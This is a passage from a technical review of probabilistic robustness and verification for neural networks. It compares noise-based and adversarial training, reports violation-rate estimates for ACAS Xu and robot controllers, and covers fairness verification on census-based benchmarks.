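In the half-space model, p = 10^−9 means the boundary is six standard deviations away. With 3,072 inputs, uniform noise has 1/3,072 of its total variance along the direction that leads straight to the boundary. If real noise has the same total variance but four times as much of it in that direction, or 0.13% of the total, the standard deviation in that direction doubles, and the boundary is only three standard deviations away. If the noise is also normally distributed, p rises to about 1 in 740, and the fleet has about 146 million violations an hour instead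 of 108.

Uniform noise can also overestimate p. If real noise has half the standard deviation of uniform noise in that direction, the boundary is 12 standard deviations away and p is about 2 × 10^−33. So even if uniform noise matches the overall strength of real noise, an extremely small p estimated with uniform noise applies to real noise only if someone has also checked the real noise in the directions to which the network is sensitive.

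A real disturbance, such as a drift in brightness, can be one that uniform noise would almost never produce. If every value in a CIFAR-10-sized image rises by half the box radius, the image stays well inside the box, but its average brightness shifts by 48 times the standard deviation expected under uniform noise.

### Tolerating a small share of violations

Probabilistic robustness can also be a goal for training. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a version developed with Chamon, Pappas and Hassani, in which the user chooses a tolerated share ρ of perturbations. An input counts as a failure only if the network mislabels more than this share of the perturbations around it. Training tries to minimize

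the probability, over inputs x with correct label y, that Pr( h(x + δ) ≠ y ) > ρ

where h(x + δ) is the network's label after a random perturbation δ.

For a general loss, which measures how wrong an output is, worst-case training minimizes the highest loss in the region around each input. Robey replaces this maximum with the ρ-essential supremum, the lowest level that the loss exceeds on no more than a share ρ of the region. Training can then ignore the worst 1% of perturbations when ρ = 1%, but only sets of perturbations with zero volume when ρ = 0.

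The motivation is that worst-case training reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, requires a difficult search for the worst perturbation, and for some kinds of classifier has no limit on how much data it may need. Robey argues that a few rare perturbations cause a disproportionate share of these problems. He reports that, in the high-dimensional settings he analyses, probabilistically robust classifiers can be as accurate on ordinary inputs as the best possible classifier. Training them also takes no more data than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, his method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points on a test of robustness to 99% of the points in a box.

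The half-space model helps to explain why the drawbacks are smaller, because it shows that the requirement is much weaker. For a classifier that depends equally on all 3,072 values, worst-case robustness requires the boundary to be at least 96 standard deviations of uniform noise away. A tolerance of 1% requires only 2.33 standard deviations, so the boundary can be 41 times closer. With a tolerance of one in a billion, it can still be 16 times closer.

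Robey presents ρ as an interpretable way to balance average and worst-case performance. It is easy to interpret as a probability, but in high dimensions it is a poor way to move between the two. For this classifier, ρ would have to be below 10^−545 to guarantee that the boundary is at least half as far away as worst-case robustness requires. Any ρ large enough to check by random sampling is much closer to the average case.

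### The worst case over noise distributions

The real noise distribution is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues consider a set of possible distributions and report the lowest probability of a correct label under any of them. They call this non-parametric probabilistic robustness.

They prove that this value is never above the probability for any single distribution in the set, and never below worst-case robustness. If the set contains every distribution within the box, the value equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions always produces the worst perturbation. The choice of set therefore determines how far the measure is from an adversarial one.

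To estimate the value, Wang and colleagues train a small model to produce harmful noise for a fixed classifier. The noise comes from a mixture of normal distributions. The model generates it at low resolution and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels change together. In the four versions, the mixture is either the same for all images or depends on the correct label, the image, or both.

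The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each entry is the percentage of correctly classified images that keep their label, and each column is a box radius in brightness levels out of 255.

| Perturbation | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned noise, same for all images | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned noise, depends on label | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
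| Learned noise, depends on image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| Learned noise, depends on both | 96.8% | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Gradient attack (PGD) | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

At 16 levels, learned noise that doesn't depend on the image caused about ten times as many errors as uniform noise in the same box. This is direct evidence that uniform noise can greatly underestimate the effect of structured noise. It underestimated the effect to varying degrees for all 12 combinations of network and dataset. When the noise depended on both label and image, 52% to 87% of images kept their label, compared with 83% to 97% under uniform noise.

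The estimates are less conservative than they appear. A mixture that may depend on both the label and the image can ignore the image, so its true lowest value can't be higher than that of a mixture that depends only on the label. Wang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and write that stronger dependence consistently gave lower values. But in the table, noise that depends on both leaves 76.3% of images correct at 16 levels, while noise that depends only on the label leaves 64.9%. The search evidently missed worse distributions, so its results are upper limits on the quantity they define, while a safety argument needs a lower limit.

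It is also unclear whether the learned noise still represents chance. Training searches for noise that causes errors, and no ordinary sensor adjusts its noise to the correct label. A set based on measurements from real cameras at different temperatures and in different lighting would make the result easier to interpret.

### Training for one threat and testing against both

If training against attacks also protected fully against noise, there would be little need to train for the two threats separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this in PRBench, the comparison of 229 networks introduced earlier. It covers ten network designs, six kinds of adversarial training, and several methods aimed at random noise. Among the latter, corruption training adds random noise to the training images, and CVaR implements Robey's approach by prioritizing the perturbations with the highest losses. A hybrid method,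 AT-PR, uses attacks to find the largest regions of violations and trains on those.

The first four columns of numbers below are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Attack" is accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The "noise" columns give the probability that an image keeps its correct label under uniform noise of radius 0.03 or 0.1, averaged over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns are these probabilities multiplied by the accuracy on clean images.

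| Training | Clean | Attack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.1 | Overall 0.03 | Overall 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | 58.5% |
| Corruption, uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.02% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 86.1% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.8% | 49.2% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
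| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.6% | 47.1% | 99.6% | 96.5% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training outperformed corruption training and CVaR even under noise, as in most of the PRBench comparisons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that separate methods for it may have limited practical use.

The last two columns qualify this conclusion. The probabilities under noise exclude images that the network misclassifies even without noise, and adversarial training produces more of these. If we count them as failures, corruption training gives about 93% accuracy at radius 0.03, compared with 84% for PGD training. Even ordinary training does better than every adversarial method at this radius, though the adversarial methods are ahead at radius 0.1.

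For someone who operates a camera, a wrong label is a failure whether or not noise caused it, so the overall figures are more relevant to the chance threat model. Zhang and colleagues changed Robey's evaluation by leaving misclassified images out of the average. They reasonably argue that a network shouldn't get credit for being stably wrong, but the change also removes the penalty for getting those images wrong. Robey's code had included them, and his definition compares each prediction with the correct label, so an image that the network always gets wrong counts as a failure.

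The results give mixed support to Robey's other claims. At radius 0.03, the CVaR network's noise scores were 3.9 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 11.4 points for PGD training. This is consistent with the claim that probabilistic robustness needs less data. Robey also expected training to take much less computation than adversarial training, but in PRBench the CVaR method took 61 seconds per pass through the data, about twice as long as PGD training. Corruption training took 3 seconds and AT-PR took 160.

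PRBench also tested Gaussian and Laplace noise, and PGD training again scored highest among the methods compared. But all three kinds of noise change each pixel independently, so they are a weak test of whether the result would hold for blur, drift or other disturbances that affect many pixels together.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* perturbs each training image by combining gradient steps with random noise, then gives slightly less weight to the perturbations with the highest losses. Compared with standard adversarial training, this method gains robustness to noise but loses some robustness to attacks, as the next table shows. "Attack" is accuracy under PGD, and "noise" is probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale tested, 0.2.

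| Dataset and network | Attack, standard | Attack, new method | Noise, standard | Noise, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.8% | 32.5% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 46.5% | 31.9% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 22.5% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 59.0% | 67.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the method loses 13 to 15 percentage points of worst-case robustness and gains 2 to 4 points under noise, though the paper calls the loss nominal. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100. At a noise scale of 0.1, the gain over standard adversarial training is at most 1.5 points in all four cases. The method is therefore attractive only for systems that encounter strong noise and face little threat from attackers.

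The reduced weight on extreme cases probably explains little of the gain. The weight is e^(−β × loss), and the paper gives 0.001 as an example value of β. At that value, a perturbation with a loss of 10, which is very high for a classifier, still gets 99% of the weight of one with zero loss. When the researchers removed the weighting, the ResNet-18 score on CIFAR-100 stayed at 59.8%, far above the 46.9% for standard training. For that network, the improvement came from the way the method generates perturbations.

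## Why is the fraction easier to interpret for small control and tabular networks?

A network that steers a small robot or screens loan applications may have only five to twenty inputs. Uniform sampling rarely matches how these inputs are distributed in use, but with so few inputs the mismatch can be small enough for the violation fraction to give an upper bound on the real failure rate.

### From a volume to a failure rate

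Suppose violations fill a share v of a region, and an input that occurs in use violates the property with probability p. The density ratio at an input is how many times more likely that input is in use than under uniform sampling. If we divide the violating part of the region into tiny pieces, the probability of each piece in use is its share of the volume times the density ratio there. Adding up the pieces gives

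p = v × average density ratio over the violating inputs

If the density ratio is nowhere above M, its average cannot be above M either, so

p ≤ M × v

This limit holds wherever the violations are. p is usually below it, because p reaches the limit only if inputs in use are as concentrated on the violations as they are anywhere. If an adversary picks the inputs, no finite M exists. Measuring an input on a different scale, such as the logarithm of a distance, changes v and M but not p.

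For independent inputs, M is the product of the individual inputs' highest density ratios. A ratio of 3 is unremarkable, since a normal distribution centred in an input's range reaches it with a standard deviation of 13% of the range's width.

| Number of inputs | M if each ratio peaks at 1.05 | M if each ratio peaks at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 243 |
| 17 | 2.3 | 130 million |
| 784 (MNIST) | 4 × 10^16 | 10^374 |
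| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10^65 | 10^1466 |

To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% with five inputs and a peak of 3, v must be at most 0.004%. About 73,000 uniform samples without a violation establish this bound with 95% confidence. With the same peak, v must be below one in 10 billion for 17 inputs and below 10^−376 for 784. Even if each of the 784 inputs were almost uniform, with a peak of 1.05, the guarantee would take about 10^19 samples.

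When inputs are correlated, M can be much larger than the product. Suppose two inputs are each uniform on their own but never differ by more than 5% of their range. All real pairs lie in a band that fills about a tenth of the square, so M is at least 10, although the product is 1.

### Counting violations in a collision-avoidance network

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, call the violation fraction the "violation rate" and show how to compute it with an ordinary worst-case verifier. The method uses the verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If the box contains both, the method cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half. Every remaining box is either entirely safe or entirely violating, and the rate is the violating boxes' share of the original box. In a small two-input example with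 values rounded to two decimals, 8,951 of 10,201 possible inputs violate the property, a rate of 87.7%.

Counting violating inputs exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose violating inputs correspond one-to-one with the assignments that make the formula true. An efficient way to count violating inputs would therefore also count those assignments efficiently, which nobody knows how to do.

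The exact counter took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, and had not finished after 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs. The two-input result is weak evidence for the method, because with inputs given to three decimals such a region has only about a million points, and a computer can run a network this small on all of them in seconds.

Marzari and colleagues therefore added an approximate counter, CountingProVe:

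1. Sample some violations and find their median along one input.
2. Cut the box at the median and keep one side at random.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count.
4. Multiply that count by 2 for every cut.

Each violation has a one-half probability of remaining after each cut, wherever the cut falls, so the estimate is correct on average. To get a lower limit, the method divides each estimate by 2^β and takes the smallest result from t runs. The chance that this limit is too high is at most 2^(−βt), or 0.8% for the chosen values β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the same procedure to safe inputs gives an upper limit.

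The main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of the two aircraft. The property requires that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five possible pieces of advice.

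Marzari and colleagues report intervals for the violation rates of 34 networks, with an average width of 2.8 percentage points and an average computing time of four hours. All 34 intervals overlap, since the highest lower limit (2.35%) is below the lowest upper limit (2.50%), so the results cannot establish that any of these networks has a lower rate than another. For one network, a worst-case verifier proved in 74 seconds that no violation exists, while the approximate counter could only show that the rate was below 2.54%.

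Plain sampling is hard to improve on for violation rates of about 2%. A million uniform samples give the rate to within 0.16 percentage points with 99% confidence, whatever the network's internal structure.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives bounds on the violation fraction that are certain, apart from possible rounding errors. Like PREMAP, its verifier repeatedly splits the input region and bounds the network's output in each part. But its parts are boxes, whose volume it can calculate exactly, while PREMAP has to estimate the volume of its polytopes by sampling. The verifier splits the most probable undecided boxes first. The boxes proved to be violating give a lower bound on the fraction, and those proved safe give an upper bound. Both bounds tighten as the program runs.

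| ACAS Xu network | CountingProVe, about 4 hours | Proved limits, 1 minute | Proved limits, 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.30–3.61% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0.10–2.61% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 1.96–4.65% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% |

The exact rates come from a later counter that ran on faster hardware and took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network. After an hour, the proved limits no longer overlap, so the ranking of these three networks is certain.

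However, the fraction can be hard to calculate even with five inputs. For two other ACAS Xu properties, each tested on one network, the fraction was still only known to be between 0% and 30% and between 0% and 15%, respectively, after an hour.

### Choosing and training controllers

Marzari and colleagues propose interpreting the rate as the probability that the network will take an unsafe action. They also suggest that developers could use it to choose between networks that all have some violations, and that training could aim to reduce it. If developers also know where the violations are, they could add those inputs to the training data or build a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions.

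Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on several of these ideas in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In the simpler of two tasks, a dot moves across a grid towards a target while avoiding obstacles. The network has eight inputs: a noisy reading of the dot's position, four obstacle sensors and the target's coordinates. The property is that the dot never moves towards an obstacle that a sensor detects.

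Each of 25 controllers completed 500 test runs, about 120,000 actions, without a collision. Yet all 25 had violations, and the average rate for each of the five training runs that produced them was between 0.05% and 0.09%. If just one action in ten took place next to an obstacle, and those states were uniform samples, each controller should have taken about 6 to 11 violating actions, and the chance of seeing none would be below 0.3%. The controllers evidently avoid most of the states in which they would fail.

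The second task is steering a wheeled robot to a target without a map. The network has 17 inputs, 15 of them distances from a laser scanner. The table shows the results for five controllers.

| Controller | Violation rate | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions in runs started near violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
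| 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |

When Corsi and colleagues started the other four controllers near the violations of controller 0, those controllers collided in only 1% to 3% of runs. The starting points in the last column are therefore not difficult for every controller. The violations are real weaknesses of one particular network, and ordinary testing rarely reaches them.

The violation rate is less convincing as a way to choose between these controllers. Controller 2 has 3.5 times the rate of controller 4 but collides only slightly more often, both in ordinary runs and near its violations. In a second set of four controllers, trained with a different algorithm, ranking by violation rate did give the same order as ranking by collisions near violations. Nine controllers are too few to settle the question, and all of them collided in only 1% or 2% of ordinary runs, so there was little difference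 to predict.

Reducing the rate during training may also be difficult. In the grid task, Corsi and colleagues mapped one controller's violations every 20 training updates and found that they moved to different parts of the grid even after its performance had levelled off. Retraining on the violations found at one stage could therefore create new ones elsewhere. Network size had a more consistent effect. Among controllers that performed about equally well in the navigation task, the average rate rose from 1.7% for two layers of 32 units to 4.6% for six layers of 256. Each average covers only four controllers, and the rates of the smaller networks varied widely.

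Building a shield requires knowing where the violations are, which the rate alone doesn't show. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents ε-ProVe, which approximates the set of all safe regions because finding the exact set is #P-hard. Its guarantees are statistical, so a shield based on it could occasionally let a violation through. Boetius and colleagues compared ε-ProVe with their own verifier on 36 pairs of ACAS Xu networks and properties. In 20 of them, ε-ProVe's upper bound on the violation fraction was lower than the one their verifier could prove within a minute.

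### A controller chooses its own inputs

A robot's position depends on every earlier action of its controller, whereas a camera's pictures don't depend on the network that labels them. For a controller, the density ratio therefore depends partly on the network under test. Two controllers with the same violation fraction can visit their violating states at very different rates, and retraining a controller changes M as well as v.

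Consider a controller whose violating states fill 1% of the state space. At each step, it enters this part with some probability if it is outside, and leaves with some probability if it is inside. In the long run, the share of time that it spends there is

chance of entering / (chance of entering + chance of leaving)

The table compares four such controllers. The last column gives the share of 100-step runs with at least one violation, counting only runs that start outside the violating part.

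| Controller | Chance of entering | Chance of leaving | Time in violation | Average visit | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to a random state at every step | 1% | 99% | 1% | 1 step | 63% |
| Enters rarely, leaves slowly | 0.1% | 9.9% | 1% | 10 steps | 10% |
| Tends to get stuck | 1% | 5% | 17% | 20 steps | 63% |
| Steers away | 0.01% | 50% | 0.02% | 2 steps | 1% |

The violation fraction is 1% in all four cases, but only the first controller behaves as uniform sampling assumes. The second is in violation 1% of the time, but its violations come in long episodes, like those of a camera whose frames share a disturbance. Multiplying 100 steps by 1% and treating the errors as independent would therefore greatly overestimate the number of runs affected. The third spends 17 times as long in violation as the first.

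Violation rates and collision rates should not be compared directly, because a violation rate is a share of states and a collision rate is a share of runs, each of which contains many decisions. Among the robot controllers tested by Corsi and colleagues, Controller 0 has a violation rate of 1.4% and collides in 2% of runs. If every decision independently had a 1.4% chance of causing a collision, 76% of 100-step runs would end in one.

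M can also be very large when a controller works well. A controller that keeps each of five quantities near its target, within a tenth of its range, stays in one part in 100,000 of the state space, so M is at least 100,000. A violation fraction of one in a million then allows a failure rate of 10%. If the violations include the states where the controller settles, it will fail repeatedly.

### Memories that could never form

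Some controllers are recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next as a summary of earlier inputs. A uniform sample of hidden states includes many that no sequence of inputs would produce.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) measured how much this matters for controllers that avoid obstacles on a grid. During training, they recorded which hidden states occurred in which situations and trained a classifier to recognise the possible combinations. They then sampled a million hidden states uniformly, discarded those the classifier rejected, and calculated the violation rate among the rest.

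| Grid | Size of hidden state | Rate, all samples | Rate, possible states only | Samples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | 11% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 13% |

Uniform sampling overestimated the rate by a factor of 17 on the smallest grid and 1.6 on the middle one, so no fixed correction would work. It also made the middle grid's controller look slightly safer than the smallest grid's, although the middle grid's controller has a rate more than nine times as high among possible states. For the smallest grid, an exact calculation over all possible states gave 1.44%, which confirms the classifier's result there. On the largest grid, the stated error margin is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be zero.

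This method removes impossible states but still counts all possible ones equally, however rarely the controller reaches them. The corrected rate therefore describes the controller's behavior after an arbitrary possible history. Calculating the failure rate in use would also require weighting each state by how often it occurs.

### Fairness in a population

A tabular network takes the fields of a record, such as a person's age, education and working hours. Some of its most important properties concern a whole population, so they have no meaning without an input distribution. One example is demographic parity, which compares how often a network says yes to members of two groups:

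P(yes, given a disadvantaged person) / P(yes, given an advantaged person) ≥ γ

A common choice for γ is 0.8. No single person can violate this requirement. Whether it holds depends on how many people have each kind of record, so we can't determine it from the share of all possible records that get a yes.

The verifier of Boetius and colleagues can handle this because it weights each box of inputs by its probability under a stated distribution. It can use any distribution for which a formula gives the probability of a box, including Bayesian networks, which describe how each field depends on others. The verifier calculates limits on the probabilities in the ratio and stops as soon as they are tight enough to decide whether parity holds. For example, if it has proved that the network's output is yes for between 30% and 31% of women and between 36% and 37% of men, the ratio must lie between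 0.81 and 0.86. This proves parity at γ = 0.8 but doesn't decide it at 0.85.

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to find the limits of their method. It draws on the census records of about 100,000 people in the United States. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to verify parity between the sexes. The smallest version uses only sex as an input. Larger versions add class of work, education, weekly hours, marital status, race, household relationship and age, in that order.

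| Number of fields | Possible records | Result for a network with 10 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | solved; checking every record is faster |
| 4 | 38,000 | solved faster than by checking every record |
| 7 | not stated | solved in under 30 minutes |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | not solved within an hour |

These times are for a ten-year-old desktop computer without a graphics processor, so better hardware would extend the range somewhat. But the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of fields, so a few more fields could cancel the gain. With four fields, enlarging the network to one layer of 10,000 hidden units or ten layers of 10 hardly affected the running time. The larger networks were no more accurate on this task, though, and their decision boundaries may have been as simple as the small networks'. A task that needs a large network could be much harder to verify.

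### Impossible people

Uniform sampling treats the fields of a record as independent, so it produces records that no real person could have. Suppose age is uniform from 0 to 90 and years of education from 0 to 20. If nobody starts school before the age of 5, one sample in six has more education than their age allows. If the record also includes years of work, uniform from 0 to 50, and nobody starts work before 15, about 45% of the samples are impossible in total. A network could treat every real person correctly and still have a violation fraction of about 45% if it fails on all the impossible records.

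Adding fields creates more contradictory records, such as a person who has never married but is listed as someone's wife. In MiniACSIncome, the 2.4 billion possible records outnumber the people in the data by more than 23,000 to one. A uniform sample would therefore consist almost entirely of records that match nobody in the data, though most of these are probably rare combinations rather than impossible ones.

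Even a carefully chosen distribution can include impossible people, and this can change the verdict. Boetius and colleagues repeated an older set of fairness tests on three very small networks that predict high incomes. The tests covered 18 cases, combining each network with three distributions of age, education and capital gains and two definitions of fairness with γ = 0.85. The distributions had no limits on these fields, so they gave some probability to negative ages. The verifier found the networks fair in all 18 cases. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the fields to realistic ranges, the verifier found the same networks fair in 14 cases and unfair in three, and timed out on the last.

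A proof of fairness therefore depends on the distribution as much as on the network. Boetius and colleagues fitted the MiniACSIncome distribution to the same records they used to train the networks, but they warn against doing this in real audits. They recommend that experts on the population construct the distribution, or that an auditor choose one that might expose unfairness.

The proof's precision may also be less useful than it appears. If we ran a network on 100,000 real records, half of them from women, and it accepted about 30% of each sex, the measured ratio would be accurate to about 2%. Errors in the assumed population could easily be larger than that. The verifier is more useful for questions we can't answer from the records, such as whether the network would still be fair if the population became older or better educated.

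### From a violation rate to failures per flight

To use a low-dimensional fraction, we first need to know how often inputs fall inside the region it is measured over. In the ACAS Xu results, for example, network 5,8 violates its property on 2.2% of the region. But the region covers only encounters in which the intruder is more than 10 miles away and flying at no more than 41 miles per hour, while the aircraft itself flies at 780 miles per hour or more. Most aircraft would never be in that situation.

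Suppose flight records show that this happens for one piece of advice in 10,000, and that no part of the region is more than five times as common as under uniform sampling. With the proved upper limit of 2.57%, the failure rate is at most

1/10,000 × 5 × 2.57% ≈ 1 in 78,000

At one piece of advice per second, this would allow a violation about every 22 hours of flight. Each violation would be a badly scored piece of advice that may not lead to danger, so the calculation also needs an estimate of how often violations cause harm. Because the situation changes little from one second to the next, the violations would probably come in clusters, as in the closed-loop example.

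With five inputs, we can estimate the density ratio from records. Dividing each input's range into four parts gives 1,024 cells, so 100,000 recorded states would average about 100 per cell. The highest count gives a rough value for M, as long as the density doesn't vary too much within a cell. With 784 inputs, even two parts per input would give about 10^236 cells, almost all of them empty. For a controller, the records must come from the version under test, because a new version may visit different states.

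Anyone with such records could also run the network on them and count the violations. For common failures, this is simpler and needs no value for M. The fraction becomes more useful when failures are too rare to appear in the records. If 100,000 independent recorded states contain no violation, the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. If M is 1,000, a proof that violations fill less than one billionth of the region would lower that limit to one in a million.
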